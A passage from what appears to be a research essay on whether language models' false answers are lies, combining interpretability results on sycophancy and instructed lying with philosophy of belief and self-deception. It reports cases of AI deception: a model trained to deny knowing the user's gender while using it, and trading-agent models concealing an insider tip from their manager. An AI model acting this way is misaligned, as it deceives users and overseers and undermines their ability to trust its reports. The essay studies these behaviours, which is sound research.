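Their head ablation gives the clearest result. They chose heads one at a time, always adding the head whose removal reduced lying the most. They tested this on questions that the model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Setting 12 of the 1,024 heads to zero lowered the rate of wrong answers under the lying prompt to about the rate without it. Because the study counts anything other than the correct answer as a lie, the probability of the correct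 answer must have risen from below 10% to roughly 90%, which general damage to the model could not cause.

Removing inverted information could not restore the correct answers either, because the model would then have to guess. The 12 heads must instead carry the effect of the instruction, and the rest of the model can still produce the correct answer without them. As in Campbell and colleagues' patches, the researchers removed the lie without changing the truth signal.

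It is unclear whether the model uses "Canberra" to produce "Melbourne". It could be choosing a well-known Australian city while avoiding the capital, which would be inversion. Or the instruction could direct it to another city associated with Australia without using the correct answer represented at the question mark. A researcher could test this by changing that representation so that it encodes Melbourne as the capital. If the model then stopped answering "Melbourne", it would have been using the information to avoid the truth.

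### What Pandey's shared heads respond to

Models also agree with false claims when nobody has told them to lie, and Pandey's preprint makes the strongest case that they detect the error when they do so. In the sycophancy prompts, a user says, in effect, "I believe the answer is Sydney. Am I correct?" Pandey ranked attention heads by how much each head's output at the last position changed when the user's answer was right instead of wrong. A second ranking was based on how much each head's output changed between true and false statements that the model had to judge with no user involved.

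In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings share 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranges from 40% to 87%. The overlap in Gemma stayed at 13 when the true/false task was replaced with another that still involved correctness, but fell to 5 when the correctness part was removed. The heads therefore seem to respond to something related to whether a claim is correct.

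In the second task, which Pandey calls "factual lying", the model reads a statement and says whether it is true, so it isn't lying. A separate "instructed lying" task requires a lie, but the prompt includes the false answer and an instruction to assert it, so the model can comply without using the truth. The overlap between these tasks shows that similar heads respond to false claims in different settings, but not that agreeing with a user works the same way in the model as lying.

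### Whether the answer depends on these heads

Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%. The heads' output had been restraining agreement, so the model was using it. But zeroing a head also removes any constant push towards "No", and losing that push would make the model agree more with correct claims as well. Pandey does not report agreement with correct claims after the ablation. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages, which preserves any constant push, also had a significant effect in Gemma-2-2B and the two larger Gemma-2 models.

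Pandey also ran a matched swap, which better isolates the truth of the claim, by copying in the shared heads' outputs from prompts in which an equally confident user was right. In Mistral-7B, this closed 19.4% of the gap in scores between the two kinds of prompt, compared with 1.0% for random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, it closed about 13%, while random heads closed almost nothing or widened the gap slightly. These heads therefore carry a modest part of the effect that a claim's correctness has on the scores.

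The direction of the shared heads' influence varies between models. The table shows how far the logit for agreeing with the false claim moved relative to the logit for disagreeing when Pandey silenced these heads, and when Pandey silenced other heads with output weights of similar size. A positive number means a shift towards agreeing.

| Model | Shared heads silenced | Matched heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
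| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |

In five of the six models, the shared heads had been pushing against agreement, although in Mistral-7B they barely differed from the matched heads. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where they had been pushing towards agreement. Zeroing the heads shifted Llama-3.3-70B's scores by a large amount, but replacing their outputs with averages raised its agreement rate by only 3 percentage points. This may be because zeroing is the harsher intervention, or because the shift in the scores rarely changed an answer.

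The paper treats these heads as one kind of circuit and says they "drive agreement" with false statements. That description fits Qwen3-8B but not Gemma, where silencing the heads increases agreement.

### Chance accuracy in Qwen3-8B

Pandey cites three models to show that silencing the heads leaves factual judgement intact. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50% before and after. The task pairs true statements with false ones, so a model would score 50% by guessing or by always giving the same answer, and Qwen3-8B's result therefore can't reveal damage. The remaining evidence comes from Gemma-2-2B, whose accuracy went from 69% to 70%, and Qwen2.5-32B, whose accuracy went from 68.5% to 67.5%.

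A probe that Pandey trained on the sycophancy prompts distinguished true from false statements in Qwen3-8B with an AUROC of 0.85, so the model's chance accuracy doesn't mean that it has no information about truth. Before the intervention, Qwen3-8B agreed with every false claim in the test set, so it may have a strong bias, like the small model that answered YES to every logic question.

This experiment is unusually useful because the model gave the false answer in every run. Silencing the shared heads lowered agreement with the false claims by 61 percentage points. If the heads carry a signal that the claim is wrong, the model was using that signal to agree, which would be inversion. A simpler possibility is that the heads also carry a general push towards "Yes", which the ablation removed too. The result doesn't settle which explanation is right. Running the same ablation on correct claims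 would help, because agreement with those claims should also fall if the heads only push towards "Yes".

### The runs on which the model agreed

The Gemma result has the opposite limitation. Out of every 100 false claims, the model had been rejecting 72 and agreeing with 28. The new agreements all came from the 72, where nothing had overridden the information, but Pandey's conclusion concerns the 28.

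The model may have had no correct information about many of those 28. The questions come from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and the paper doesn't mention limiting them to ones that each model could answer. Suppose Gemma could tell whether a statement was true or false for a share *k* of them and guessed on the rest. Its accuracy would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, and setting this to 69% gives *k* = 38%. This rough estimate could be too low if the model was biased towards one answer or the statements were awkwardly worded. But it is low enough that the model could have accepted 28% of the false claims because it didn't recognise them as false.

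We can't settle this from the head rankings, because they average over all the prompts, whether the model answered correctly or not. If the signal were strong on the 72 successful runs and missing on the 28 failed ones, the average would still be large. We also can't safely assume that an effect on successful runs carries over to failed ones, because the interventions in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* had little effect where the model had favoured the wrong answer.

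Pandey's lens traces separate runs where the model agreed with a user who was wrong from runs where it disagreed. The measure is the average score on the runs where it disagreed minus the average on the runs where it agreed. This difference peaked at 127% above its last-layer value in Gemma-2-2B and 89% above it in Mistral-7B, but in Llama-3.1-70B it was largest at the last layer.

The peaks in the smaller models are not good evidence of a late override. If the model had favoured the correct answer on the agreeing runs and abandoned it late, those runs should have looked like the disagreeing ones in the middle layers, with the difference growing towards the end. A large difference in the middle suggests that the two groups had already separated. Lens scores can also change scale from layer to layer, so the later shrinking of the difference in these models may partly reflect the lens. The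 steady growth in Llama-3.1-70B fits a late override somewhat better, although a gradual decision would look the same.

Pandey's results don't show whether the information in these runs was outweighed, pre-empted or absent. Chen and colleagues did restrict their analysis to questions on which the user's opinion changed a correct answer, and their results suggest pre-emption. But their model had to pick from several options, while Pandey's had to judge a claim the user had already made. A model might retrieve the wrong option in the first format and still detect the false claim in the second.

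### Less agreement, same heads

Pandey also compares Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta built from the same base model with updated post-training. The older version agreed with 39% of false claims, and the newer one agreed with 3.5%. The heads that respond to false claims hardly changed. The rankings shared 57 of their top 72 heads in the older version and 51 in the newer one.

Pandey also removed the direction in the residual stream that separates prompts where the user is wrong from prompts where the user is right. This raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and by 27 in the newer one. Part of this difference arises because the newer model started with more correct answers that the ablation could reverse. As a share of the claims each model had rejected, the net change was about 17% in the older model and 28% in the newer one.

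The paper concludes that the new training masked the sycophancy circuit without removing it. But if the information along this direction reduces agreement, as the ablation suggests, we would expect it to persist in a model that agrees less. Training may have strengthened its influence on the answer (a larger *w* in the toy model) or weakened the influence of the user's opinion (a *p* closer to zero). Either change could allow information that was previously outweighed to determine the answer. The comparison supports the view that the newer model reads the information when it rejects a false claim. It is weaker evidence about the older model's 39%, because the two versions may differ in other ways and the ablation mainly shows what happens on runs where the model had resisted.

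A more direct test would repeat the matched swap on the shared heads, using only questions that the model answers correctly when asked plainly and only runs where it then accepts a user's false claim.

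## Whether unread information counts as something the model believes

Jayabahu's Llama and Mistral models gave every rival the same value for a secret bit, even though a probe could recover the true one. Suppose further tests confirmed that the scores for these answers didn't depend on the bit at all. There is a short argument that the false ones would then not be lies:

1. A speaker lies only if it believes that what it says is false.
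2. A state is a belief only if it can guide what its holder does.
3. Unread information guides nothing that the model does.
4. So unread information is not a belief.
5. So a false answer that contradicts only unread information is not a lie.

Research on lie detection often starts by linking lying to belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Everyday usage typically also requires an intention to deceive, so fewer statements would count as lies.

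In the date experiment, Gemma 2 2B left one copy of the date unread but used the date in some other form. So a researcher who shows that one copy isn't a belief still has to look for other copies before concluding that the model lacks the belief.

Most of the disagreement is about what a belief must be able to do.

### Why belief requires use

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree has no beliefs about it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to distinguish information, which needs only a reliable correlation, from representation in a stronger sense. A state represents something in this sense only if how the system uses the state depends on what the state is about.

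Baker and colleagues note that machine learning researchers sometimes use "representation" more loosely, for any internal state that carries information about the input. But a person who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side, although their visual states carry as much information about the scene as before. To explain this mistake as a misrepresentation, they explain, we also need to consider what the states are for or how the rest of the system can use them.

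Harding (2023) proposes a test for the use condition in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding says activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. A probe can test whether the activations carry the information. To find out whether the model uses it on a particular input, the test changes the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for all other properties are unaffected. If the model's output gets worse, the model was using the information on that input. The change has to work against every plausible probe because nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information.

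Whether an output gets "worse" depends on the task. In the toy model, removing inverted information raises the margin from −1 to 0. This improves the output if the task is to tell the truth, so the information fails Harding's test even though the model was using it. If the task is to lie, the same change makes the output worse and the information passes. In studies of false answers, it is therefore safer to count a change in either direction as use. *Representation in large language models* gives conditions on use that are closely related to Harding's, but argues that a general account of representation shouldn't be relative to a task.

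Harding's third condition also helps distinguish two kinds of false answer. If pressure makes the activations mark Sydney as Australia's capital, the model misrepresents the fact, and correcting the signal should improve the answer. If the activations correctly mark Canberra but no later layer reads them, there is no misrepresentation to correct.

Harding's criteria apply to parts of a model and leave open what the model as a whole believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, address belief directly. They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

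- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and it fits with what the model represents about the sentence's negation and about combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model tends to use it, "in a role appropriate for belief", to work out the probabilities of its next token.

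A researcher can test for accuracy, coherence and uniformity with probes alone, although probes often fail these tests. In earlier work by the same two philosophers, adding negated sentences to a set of common facts lowered a probe's accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. But even if a signal passed all three tests perfectly, the model might not use it.

Herrmann and Levinstein include use among their criteria for belief because beliefs guide action in both everyday psychology and decision theory. They also want a model's beliefs to help explain why it performs well. If a truth signal makes no difference to performance, something else must explain that performance.

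They illustrate the condition with a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If a researcher pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model switches its recommendation from the umbrella to the newspaper, this is evidence that the model was using that representation. Accurate beliefs are also useful for deception, so information that a model inverts to give a false answer can meet the condition too.

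### Why use may not be enough

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) describes psychological states that help produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. One example comes from experiments in which people looked at two patterns of random dots, one with each eye. When the experimenter shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section appeared to stand in front of the rest or behind it. People believed what they saw but couldn't say why. Their visual systems must have registered the shift between the two patterns, yet it seems wrong to say that the people had a belief about it.

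Stich gives two reasons for this intuition. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them, and they can combine their beliefs with almost any others to draw new conclusions. Suppose a linguist believes a certain rule of grammar, then learns that if the rule holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. An ordinary speaker whose language system stores the same rule won't conclude this, even after learning the same thing, because the stored rule is mostly unavailable for reasoning with the speaker's beliefs.

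Both of Stich's marks of belief are disputed. Gilbert Harman, whom Stich criticises, counts even the stimulation of the retina as a belief, because a perceiver uses it in inference as one uses beliefs. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that non-verbal states are as good candidates for belief as verbal ones, because philosophers have overestimated the sophistication of verbal states and underestimated that of non-verbal ones. But these disputes are about whether particular states that people use count as beliefs. Even Harman's standard excludes unread information, because it plays no part in any inference.

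The disputes matter more for information that the model does read. For example, if the signal in Pandey's shared heads affects only whether the model agrees with a user, Stich would probably not call that signal a belief that the claim is false.

A researcher could test how well such a signal combines with other information by adding an arbitrary rule to the prompt, such as ending the reply with "blue" if the user's claim is false. If the model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia but ends with "blue", and omits "blue" when the user's claim is true, it has combined the information with a rule it had never seen before.

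### Beliefs that go unused for a moment

The strongest objection to the argument is that people don't lose a belief whenever they fail to use it. Stich points out that a woman still believes her mother had a certain maiden name while she is thinking about something else. Sometimes people can't retrieve a belief even when they need it. In an example from *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019), Jack can't remember who lives in apartment 23-H when someone asks him, but when someone asks how he knows his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H.

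If Jack had answered the first question with the wrong name, we wouldn't conclude that he had never known the right one. Similarly, a model that gives the answer "Sydney" when a user insists on it may answer "Canberra" when the user simply asks. So a single run in which the model didn't read the information doesn't show that it lacks the belief.

The objection relies on a gap between the argument's premises. A belief must be able to guide behaviour, but an experiment on one false answer shows only that the information didn't guide that answer. We therefore need to distinguish using the information on one occasion from being disposed to use it across occasions. Let *e*ᵢ be the change in the logit margin on run *i* when a researcher changes only this information. The model uses the information on run *i* if *e*ᵢ is not zero, leaving aside compensation and effects that cancel. Whether the model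 is disposed to use the information depends on *e*ᵢ over many runs, with different wordings, users and tasks.

Harding's test concerns a single input, so it measures use on an occasion. Herrmann and Levinstein require only that the model *tends* to use the representation, which is a disposition. The tests in this field differ in the same way:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Change the information on the pressured run and measure the margin | Use on that occasion |
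| Ask the same question without pressure | A disposition to answer correctly, but not which internal state is responsible |
| Compare the scores for true and false claims over many pressured prompts | A disposition to respond to truth, or something correlated with it, under pressure, but not which runs show it |
| Change the information on many prompts and average the effects | A disposition to use this information, although the average can hide runs with no effect |
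| Set new tasks for which the information matters | How widely the disposition extends |

The usual filter on unpressured answers tests what a model is disposed to say. Cooney and colleagues built a set of about 5,000 trivia samples with prompts that led models either to lie or to be honest. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, taking a correct answer as evidence that the model believes it. But they warn that some prompts, such as requests to play a role, may lead the model to sincerely believe the false answer.

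Researchers can more easily test whether a model used information on a particular occasion than whether a person did. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model begins each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. A researcher can therefore repeat a run with only the information changed, but cannot return Jack to the moment when he forgot his neighbour's name.

Making the same change on plain runs helps show whether unread information is like a forgotten name. If the change had an effect on plain runs but not under pressure, that would mean the model normally uses this information. The redirected attention heads in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* may be such a case. Stich similarly says that we might still call an inaccessible state a belief if there were evidence that some mechanism was actively blocking access to it.

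If the change has no effect on plain runs either, and no other component has compensated, we have no reason to think that the model is disposed to use this copy of the information. The best candidate for such a case so far is the copy of the date that Gemma left unread, at least for the questions that Fadnavis and colleagues tested. The argument that unread information is not a belief seems right in such a case.

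The claim is therefore too strong, and should cover only information that the model has no disposition to use. A false answer can contradict information the model is disposed to use without being a lie. If Jack misremembers his neighbour's name and gives the wrong one, he still believes, in some sense, that she is called Beatrice Ogden. But he isn't lying, because that belief played no part in his answer.

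Cooney and colleagues define lying with a similar restriction. They require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, whereas earlier work counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context. Under the stricter definition, a model that did not use the correct information when it said "Sydney" was probably not lying, even if it uses that information at other times and has the belief more generally. Under the earlier definition, it may have been lying.

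### Information available for one purpose and not another

Elga and Rayo's "access table" is useful for information that is read elsewhere. It lists the information available to someone in each kind of situation. The first four rows below follow their examples. The last two apply the idea to Jayabahu's Llama and Mistral models, assuming the bit has no hidden effect on the scores for their answers to rivals.

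| Who | Situation | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Someone gives a name and asks for the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Jack | Someone gives the apartment and asks for the name | None |
| A cyclist | Turning right | Steer left first |
| A cyclist | Explaining how to turn right | Steer right |
| Jayabahu's models | An ally asks for the bit | The bit's true value |
| Jayabahu's models | A rival asks for the bit | None |

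The closest human parallel to a model that answers falsely while using the correct information elsewhere is a cyclist explaining how to turn. To turn right, a cyclist typically starts by steering left. All competent cyclists do this, but most say they steer right. They aren't lying, even though their explanation is false and the correct information guides their hands.

Elga and Rayo also describe a patient with a visual disorder who couldn't state the angle of a slot or hold a card at the same angle, but who turned the card correctly when she put it through the slot. The information was available for posting the card but not for reporting the angle. A wrong guess about the angle would also have been an honest error.

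As in the cyclist's explanation, Jayabahu's models have the correct information but don't use it when they give a rival a false answer. This comparison concerns only access to information, so it doesn't settle how we should describe a model that training has led to give rivals an answer regardless of the truth.

Different behaviour on two tasks is not enough to show that information is read elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues trained a version of Qwen 3.6 27B to believe that its user is female and to deny knowing this. When asked to translate text that included "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, the model used the feminine forms "allée" for "went" and "contente" for "pleased". When asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender.

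Before replying to the direct question, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it. If this reasoning reflects how the model arrived at its reply, the information was available both times and the denial was a lie. Without the reasoning, the model would look like the patient with the card, able to use the information for one task but not to report it. A researcher would then have to change the information about gender and check whether the denial depended on it.

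Cooney and colleagues recognise that their method is partly circular. To show that a model believes something contrary to its answer, they have to detect its lie in at least one setting, so they can test only models whose beliefs are detectable somewhere, in this case in written reasoning. They also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. For example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have learned only to produce those words.

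### How much use makes a belief

Elga and Rayo suggest attributing a belief to someone only when their access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with that belief. They reject the rule that someone believes something if they can access the information in at least one situation. On their view, Jayabahu's models don't necessarily believe that the bit is 1 just because they tell allies so. We would need to know what else the models can do with the information.

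Sometimes neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" describes someone's state of mind well. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a clean-shaven man. A second witness picks clean-shaven men but helps draw a bearded one. Both are confused about the culprit's beard, but knowing that doesn't help predict what either will do. Similarly, if a model gives different answers about Australia's capital, listing the situations in which it says "Canberra" may be more informative than deciding what it really believes.

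Access tables can also make the difference between pre-empted and unread information irrelevant to belief. For Elga and Rayo, someone who can produce information quickly need not have stored it in advance. They compare this to a book buyer who wants fast delivery and doesn't care whether the seller keeps the book in a warehouse or prints it on demand. Two models might both answer "Canberra" to a plain question and "Sydney" under pressure, even if the pressured model forms the correct answer without reading it in one case and never forms it in the other. Their access tables would be the same, at least for these two questions.

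Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for an internal representation of truth. They acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require one, but think that a language model's behaviour alone provides too little evidence, and that its activations are unusually easy to inspect. On their view, an internal difference between two models that behave the same way could matter. Even in humans, limited access to information has more than one explanation. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts Elga and Rayo's approach with an alternative.

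It is also unclear how many kinds of behaviour a belief has to guide. Herrmann and Levinstein treat use as a matter of degree and count effects on output probabilities as well as on the chosen text. A signal that slightly lowers the probability of "Sydney" without changing the answer could therefore count as slightly belief-like. Stich's standard is harder to meet. He requires beliefs to be accessible to consciousness, which is hard to apply because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a language model. Researchers can test whether the model reports the information when asked, but Stich expects this only of a cooperative speaker with no motive to deceive. A denial from a model that may be lying is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the belief.

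Other researchers doubt that the concept of belief applies to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Shanahan, Bender and others, who tend to argue that a bare language model only predicts sequences of words, so it doesn't really know anything. They reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so was useful. A model trained to predict text might track the truth for a similar reason.

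This reply shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that researchers may find no representation that meets their conditions, in which case describing models as having beliefs would probably not be useful. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements can differ even between closely related types of statement, which Herrmann and Levinstein see as weak evidence against uniformity. They also set aside other grounds for scepticism, such as doubts about whether a model's words refer to anything or express an intention to communicate.

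If the sceptics are right, no false answer from a model is a lie in the sense that requires belief, whether or not the model used the correct information to choose that answer.

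## Lie, self-deception or honest error: what each result supports

Even if a language model can have beliefs, a false answer that contradicts one of them isn't necessarily a lie. An actor who says on stage that he is dying doesn't believe it, but he isn't lying. To classify the answer "Sydney", we need to know what lying requires besides a contrary belief and how it differs from self-deception.

### Two views of lying

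The traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Someone who says something false but believes it has therefore made an honest error. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies by this definition when he tries to mislead his interrogators by naming a cemetery as his comrade's hiding place, even though the comrade happens to be there.

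Philosophers disagree most about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Deceptionists think it does. Non-deceptionists point to a witness who testifies falsely because the defendant's associates might otherwise kill him. He doesn't want anyone to believe his testimony, but he still seems to be lying. Some non-deceptionists require instead that the speaker vouch for the statement or genuinely assert it, which excludes actors and people speaking ironically.

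Researchers who build lie detectors often leave intention out, as Cooney and colleagues do. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They point out that the words alone may not show whether a model is lying. If two models deny having a certain goal in the same words and only one of them has it, only that model is lying.

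Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing something if any of three conditions holds:

- The context contains clear evidence for it.
- The model says it once the researcher removes the pressure to say otherwise.
- The model has learned from training data that it could not have predicted well without treating it as true.

The second condition is too broad for our purposes because it works like the usual filter on unpressured answers. It could count an answer as a knowing falsehood even if the model never formed the correct information on that run.

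### Self-deception as sincere avowal

On the traditional model of self-deception, a person knows the truth and intentionally gets herself to believe the opposite. This seems to require her to hold contradictory beliefs and to fall for a trick she knows she is playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes several ways to avoid these paradoxes. In one, proposed by the philosopher Robert Audi, the self-deceiver sincerely avows the false claim without believing it, while her contrary belief guides other things she does.

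The entry gives the example of Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology and doesn't need to look at her test results. But she rushes off when her teacher tries to discuss her grades, and she ignores an email with the subject line "your class performance". Her behavior suggests a different belief from the one she states.

Critics doubt that this is self-deception. Lynch objects that people who believe the truth and just say otherwise hardly seem deceived. Mele asks why someone who sincerely avows a claim wouldn't also believe it to some degree, and suggests that only suspecting the truth could explain behaviour like Ellen's. On his account, people can deceive themselves without also believing the truth. For example, Allison misreads the evidence and concludes that her daughter has no learning difficulties because she wants that to be true. Her false belief isn't an innocent mistake, since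 it comes from that bias.

### From causal history to verdict

If the correct information is absent, the answer "Sydney" is an honest error, because the model has no contrary belief. Some philosophers would make an exception, because they think a speaker who has no view on a question but asserts an answer without qualification is lying. To apply this standard to a model, a researcher would need evidence that the model represents its own ignorance and answers confidently anyway.

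A pre-empted answer is also an error, since the model had no correct answer to contradict on that run, but it may differ from an ordinary mistake. If the user's opinion misdirects retrieval because training rewarded the model for pleasing users, the model would resemble Allison. The answer might then count as self-deception on Mele's account, if such training creates anything like a motive. It would not count as self-deception on Audi's account, because no contrary belief is guiding the model's other behaviour.

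Finding that none of the model's outputs depend on the information also favours honest error, because there is no sign that the model was aware of it when it answered.

To make a case for self-deception on Audi's account, a researcher needs to show that the contrary information affects some behaviour other than the false answer. Suppose a model agrees that Sydney is the capital, but books a flight to Canberra when the user asks to visit the national parliament. If changing the model's internal information that Canberra is the capital changes the booking but not the answer, then what the model says conflicts with what it does, as in Ellen's case.

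This split can also occur without self-deception. A cyclist who wrongly explains how to turn uses correct information when riding but not when explaining, and no motive keeps the explanation false. Self-deception requires such a motive, and the false statement must also be sincere. Ellen would presumably say the same thing to a friend who had no stake in her grades, whereas a model that names Canberra as soon as the user stops insisting looks more compliant than self-deceived.

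Ellen also avoids evidence, and a researcher could test for similar behavior in a model with a search tool. If the model searched less often when the user's claim was false, and changing only the truth signal removed the difference, the correct information would be causing the model to avoid evidence of its error. That would be much closer to Ellen's case than the flight booking is.

A model may also be lying if it uses the information elsewhere but not in producing its answer. Suppose a flatterer tells every singer that the performance was wonderful, whatever he thinks of it. He is still lying if he is thinking about the wrong notes as he says it. The comparable evidence for a model would be that it wrote, just before answering, that the capital is Canberra but that it should agree with the user.

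If a model's correct information influenced its answer but was outweighed, several verdicts are possible, including a lie and an honest error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Teresa asks her husband Jacobo whether her new dress looks good. He thinks it is ugly and too tight, but says yes. His opinion presumably pushed him towards saying no, but his wish to please her was stronger, so he told a white lie. Someone who writes last year's date in early January also has the correct information, but habit outweighs it, and the mistake is only a slip. Conformity is harder to classify, because a person who repeats the group's answer may be hiding a disagreement or may have started to doubt their own judgement.

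In all these cases, removing the correct information would make the false answer more likely, so the direction of the effect can't distinguish them. Some models' errors look more like habit than flattery. For instance, the small model that answered YES to every logic question already had this bias before instruction tuning.

A false answer that the model produced by inverting its internal information is the best candidate for a lie. A guide who wants to send a rival the wrong way has to use his knowledge of the right way to choose a wrong one, and would point in a different direction if the facts were different. Habit and deference don't normally make a wrong answer depend on the facts in this way.

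But inversion can also result from a misunderstanding, as when Qwen3-4B apparently attached arbitrary answer letters to the wrong verdicts in the logic task. Similarly, a voter who misreads a ballot may mark the wrong box. The mark still depends on the voter's real preference, but the voter isn't lying. A researcher who finds inverted information should therefore vary the wording and the answer labels to check whether the model associates each answer with the right meaning.

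### What an override still lacks

A false answer that overrides the model's internal information is a lie only if the model also uses that information broadly enough for it to count as a belief, and is making a real assertion.

The second requirement is a problem for much of the evidence on inversion, because that evidence comes from models that researchers told to lie. If a user asks for a lie about Australia's capital and the model replies "Melbourne", the user knows the answer is false. A deceptionist wouldn't call this a lie, and a non-deceptionist who requires an assertion probably wouldn't either. These experiments can show that a model uses the truth to produce a falsehood, but doing so on request may be closer to playing a game than to lying.

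Sycophancy raises a different difficulty, because the user in the Sydney example already believes the false claim and the model doesn't need to create that belief. A flatterer may care more about seeming to agree than about whether the user thinks Sydney is the capital. Some versions of the definition allow for this by requiring only that the speaker intend to mislead the listener about what the speaker believes.

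Intention can be partly tested in a language model, because part of it is a causal question. If a model gives a false answer because that answer would mislead someone, it should be less likely to give it when the listener already knows the truth or when misleading them no longer helps.

### Testing whether misleading someone matters

Shkolnikov tested this in a September 2026 preprint, using Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One experiment first measured how often sampling alone produces false reports. The models read a 20-line equipment log and answered questions about it, such as whether a log with seven warnings contained more than five. Shkolnikov recorded the scores for "Yes" and "No" before sampling an answer, and found that some sampled answers were false even though the correct answer had the higher score.

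The sampling settings left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false. If every case counts equally, the rate over all cases was about 5% for Gemma and 1% for Qwen. Some of these false answers may have come from cases where the model had miscounted and preferred the wrong answer. The experiment shows that a false report can contradict the model's own scores, but that this was fairly rare.

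The main experiments adapted the insider-trading scenario. The model plays Alpha, an automated trading system that receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asks, "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?" Shkolnikov measured the preference for concealing the tip as

*q* = P(conceal) / (P(conceal) + P(admit))

using the model's probabilities for the two answers. In one version, Amy knows nothing about the origin of the trade beyond what Alpha reports. In the other, she already knows about the tip. Concealment had no effect on the trading gains in either version.

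When Amy didn't already know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. We would expect this if the preference depended partly on whether the answer could mislead her. But the effect varied greatly with the form of the question. Some questions, such as "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?", reversed the meaning of the answers, so that "Yes" concealed the tip.

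| Model | Effect when "No" conceals | Effect when "Yes" conceals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 59 points | 8 points | 33 points |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 25 points | 1 point | 13 points |

One possible explanation is that Amy's ignorance has two effects, a push *c* towards concealment and a push *n* towards "No" whatever the question. For Gemma, *c* + *n* = 59 and *c* − *n* = 8, which gives *c* = 33.5 and *n* = 25.5. For Qwen, *c* = 13 and *n* = 12. The general push towards "No" would then be almost as large as the push towards concealment, perhaps because of the phrase "no information" in the prompt's description of Amy. This calculation is rough, since effects on probabilities don't simply add. Still, it suggests that both forms of the question are necessary and the evidence is considerably stronger for Gemma than for Qwen.

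A follow-up varied how much Amy's own records revealed and whether she would read the report. It could not establish that the expected change in her beliefs explained the effect, partly because the models did not reliably distinguish the intermediate level of knowledge from the others.

The experiment also doesn't show that the models used the truth to choose the false answer. Alpha receives the tip in every version, so "No" is always the wrong answer to the original question. A model might prefer to tell an uninformed manager "No" whether or not a tip had arrived. Adding a version without a tip would test this, and changing only the internal information about the tip would be a better test.

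The evidence that models mislead for gain is weaker. Shkolnikov gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns and varied whether concealment protected or forfeited the gains from the trade. A model pursuing that objective should conceal more in the first case and less in the second. On questions where "No" conceals, the objective increased concealment in both cases, though by less when concealment forfeited the gains. Gemma's concealment rose by 12 points when it protected the gains and 3 points when it forfeited them, and Qwen's rose by 9 and 4 points.

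However, the models failed the checks of whether they understood the payoffs in these conditions, so the comparison can't show whether they were insensitive to the gains or had misunderstood the rules. In a separate exploratory test, Shkolnikov described Alpha as fictional and gave the model its own experimental score. That score changed concealment by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 points for Alpha's gains. The two kinds of stakes aren't directly comparable, but the result is some evidence that rewards can affect the preference.

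Even a clear effect would not show where the aim to mislead came from. Shkolnikov found that prompts stating the tactic of hiding the source raised concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with prompts giving only an objective and a reason to conceal. This doesn't rule out lying, since a lie doesn't have to be the speaker's own idea, but it is a reason not to infer from one concealed trade that the model has deceptive aims of its own.

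### Lies settled at an earlier token

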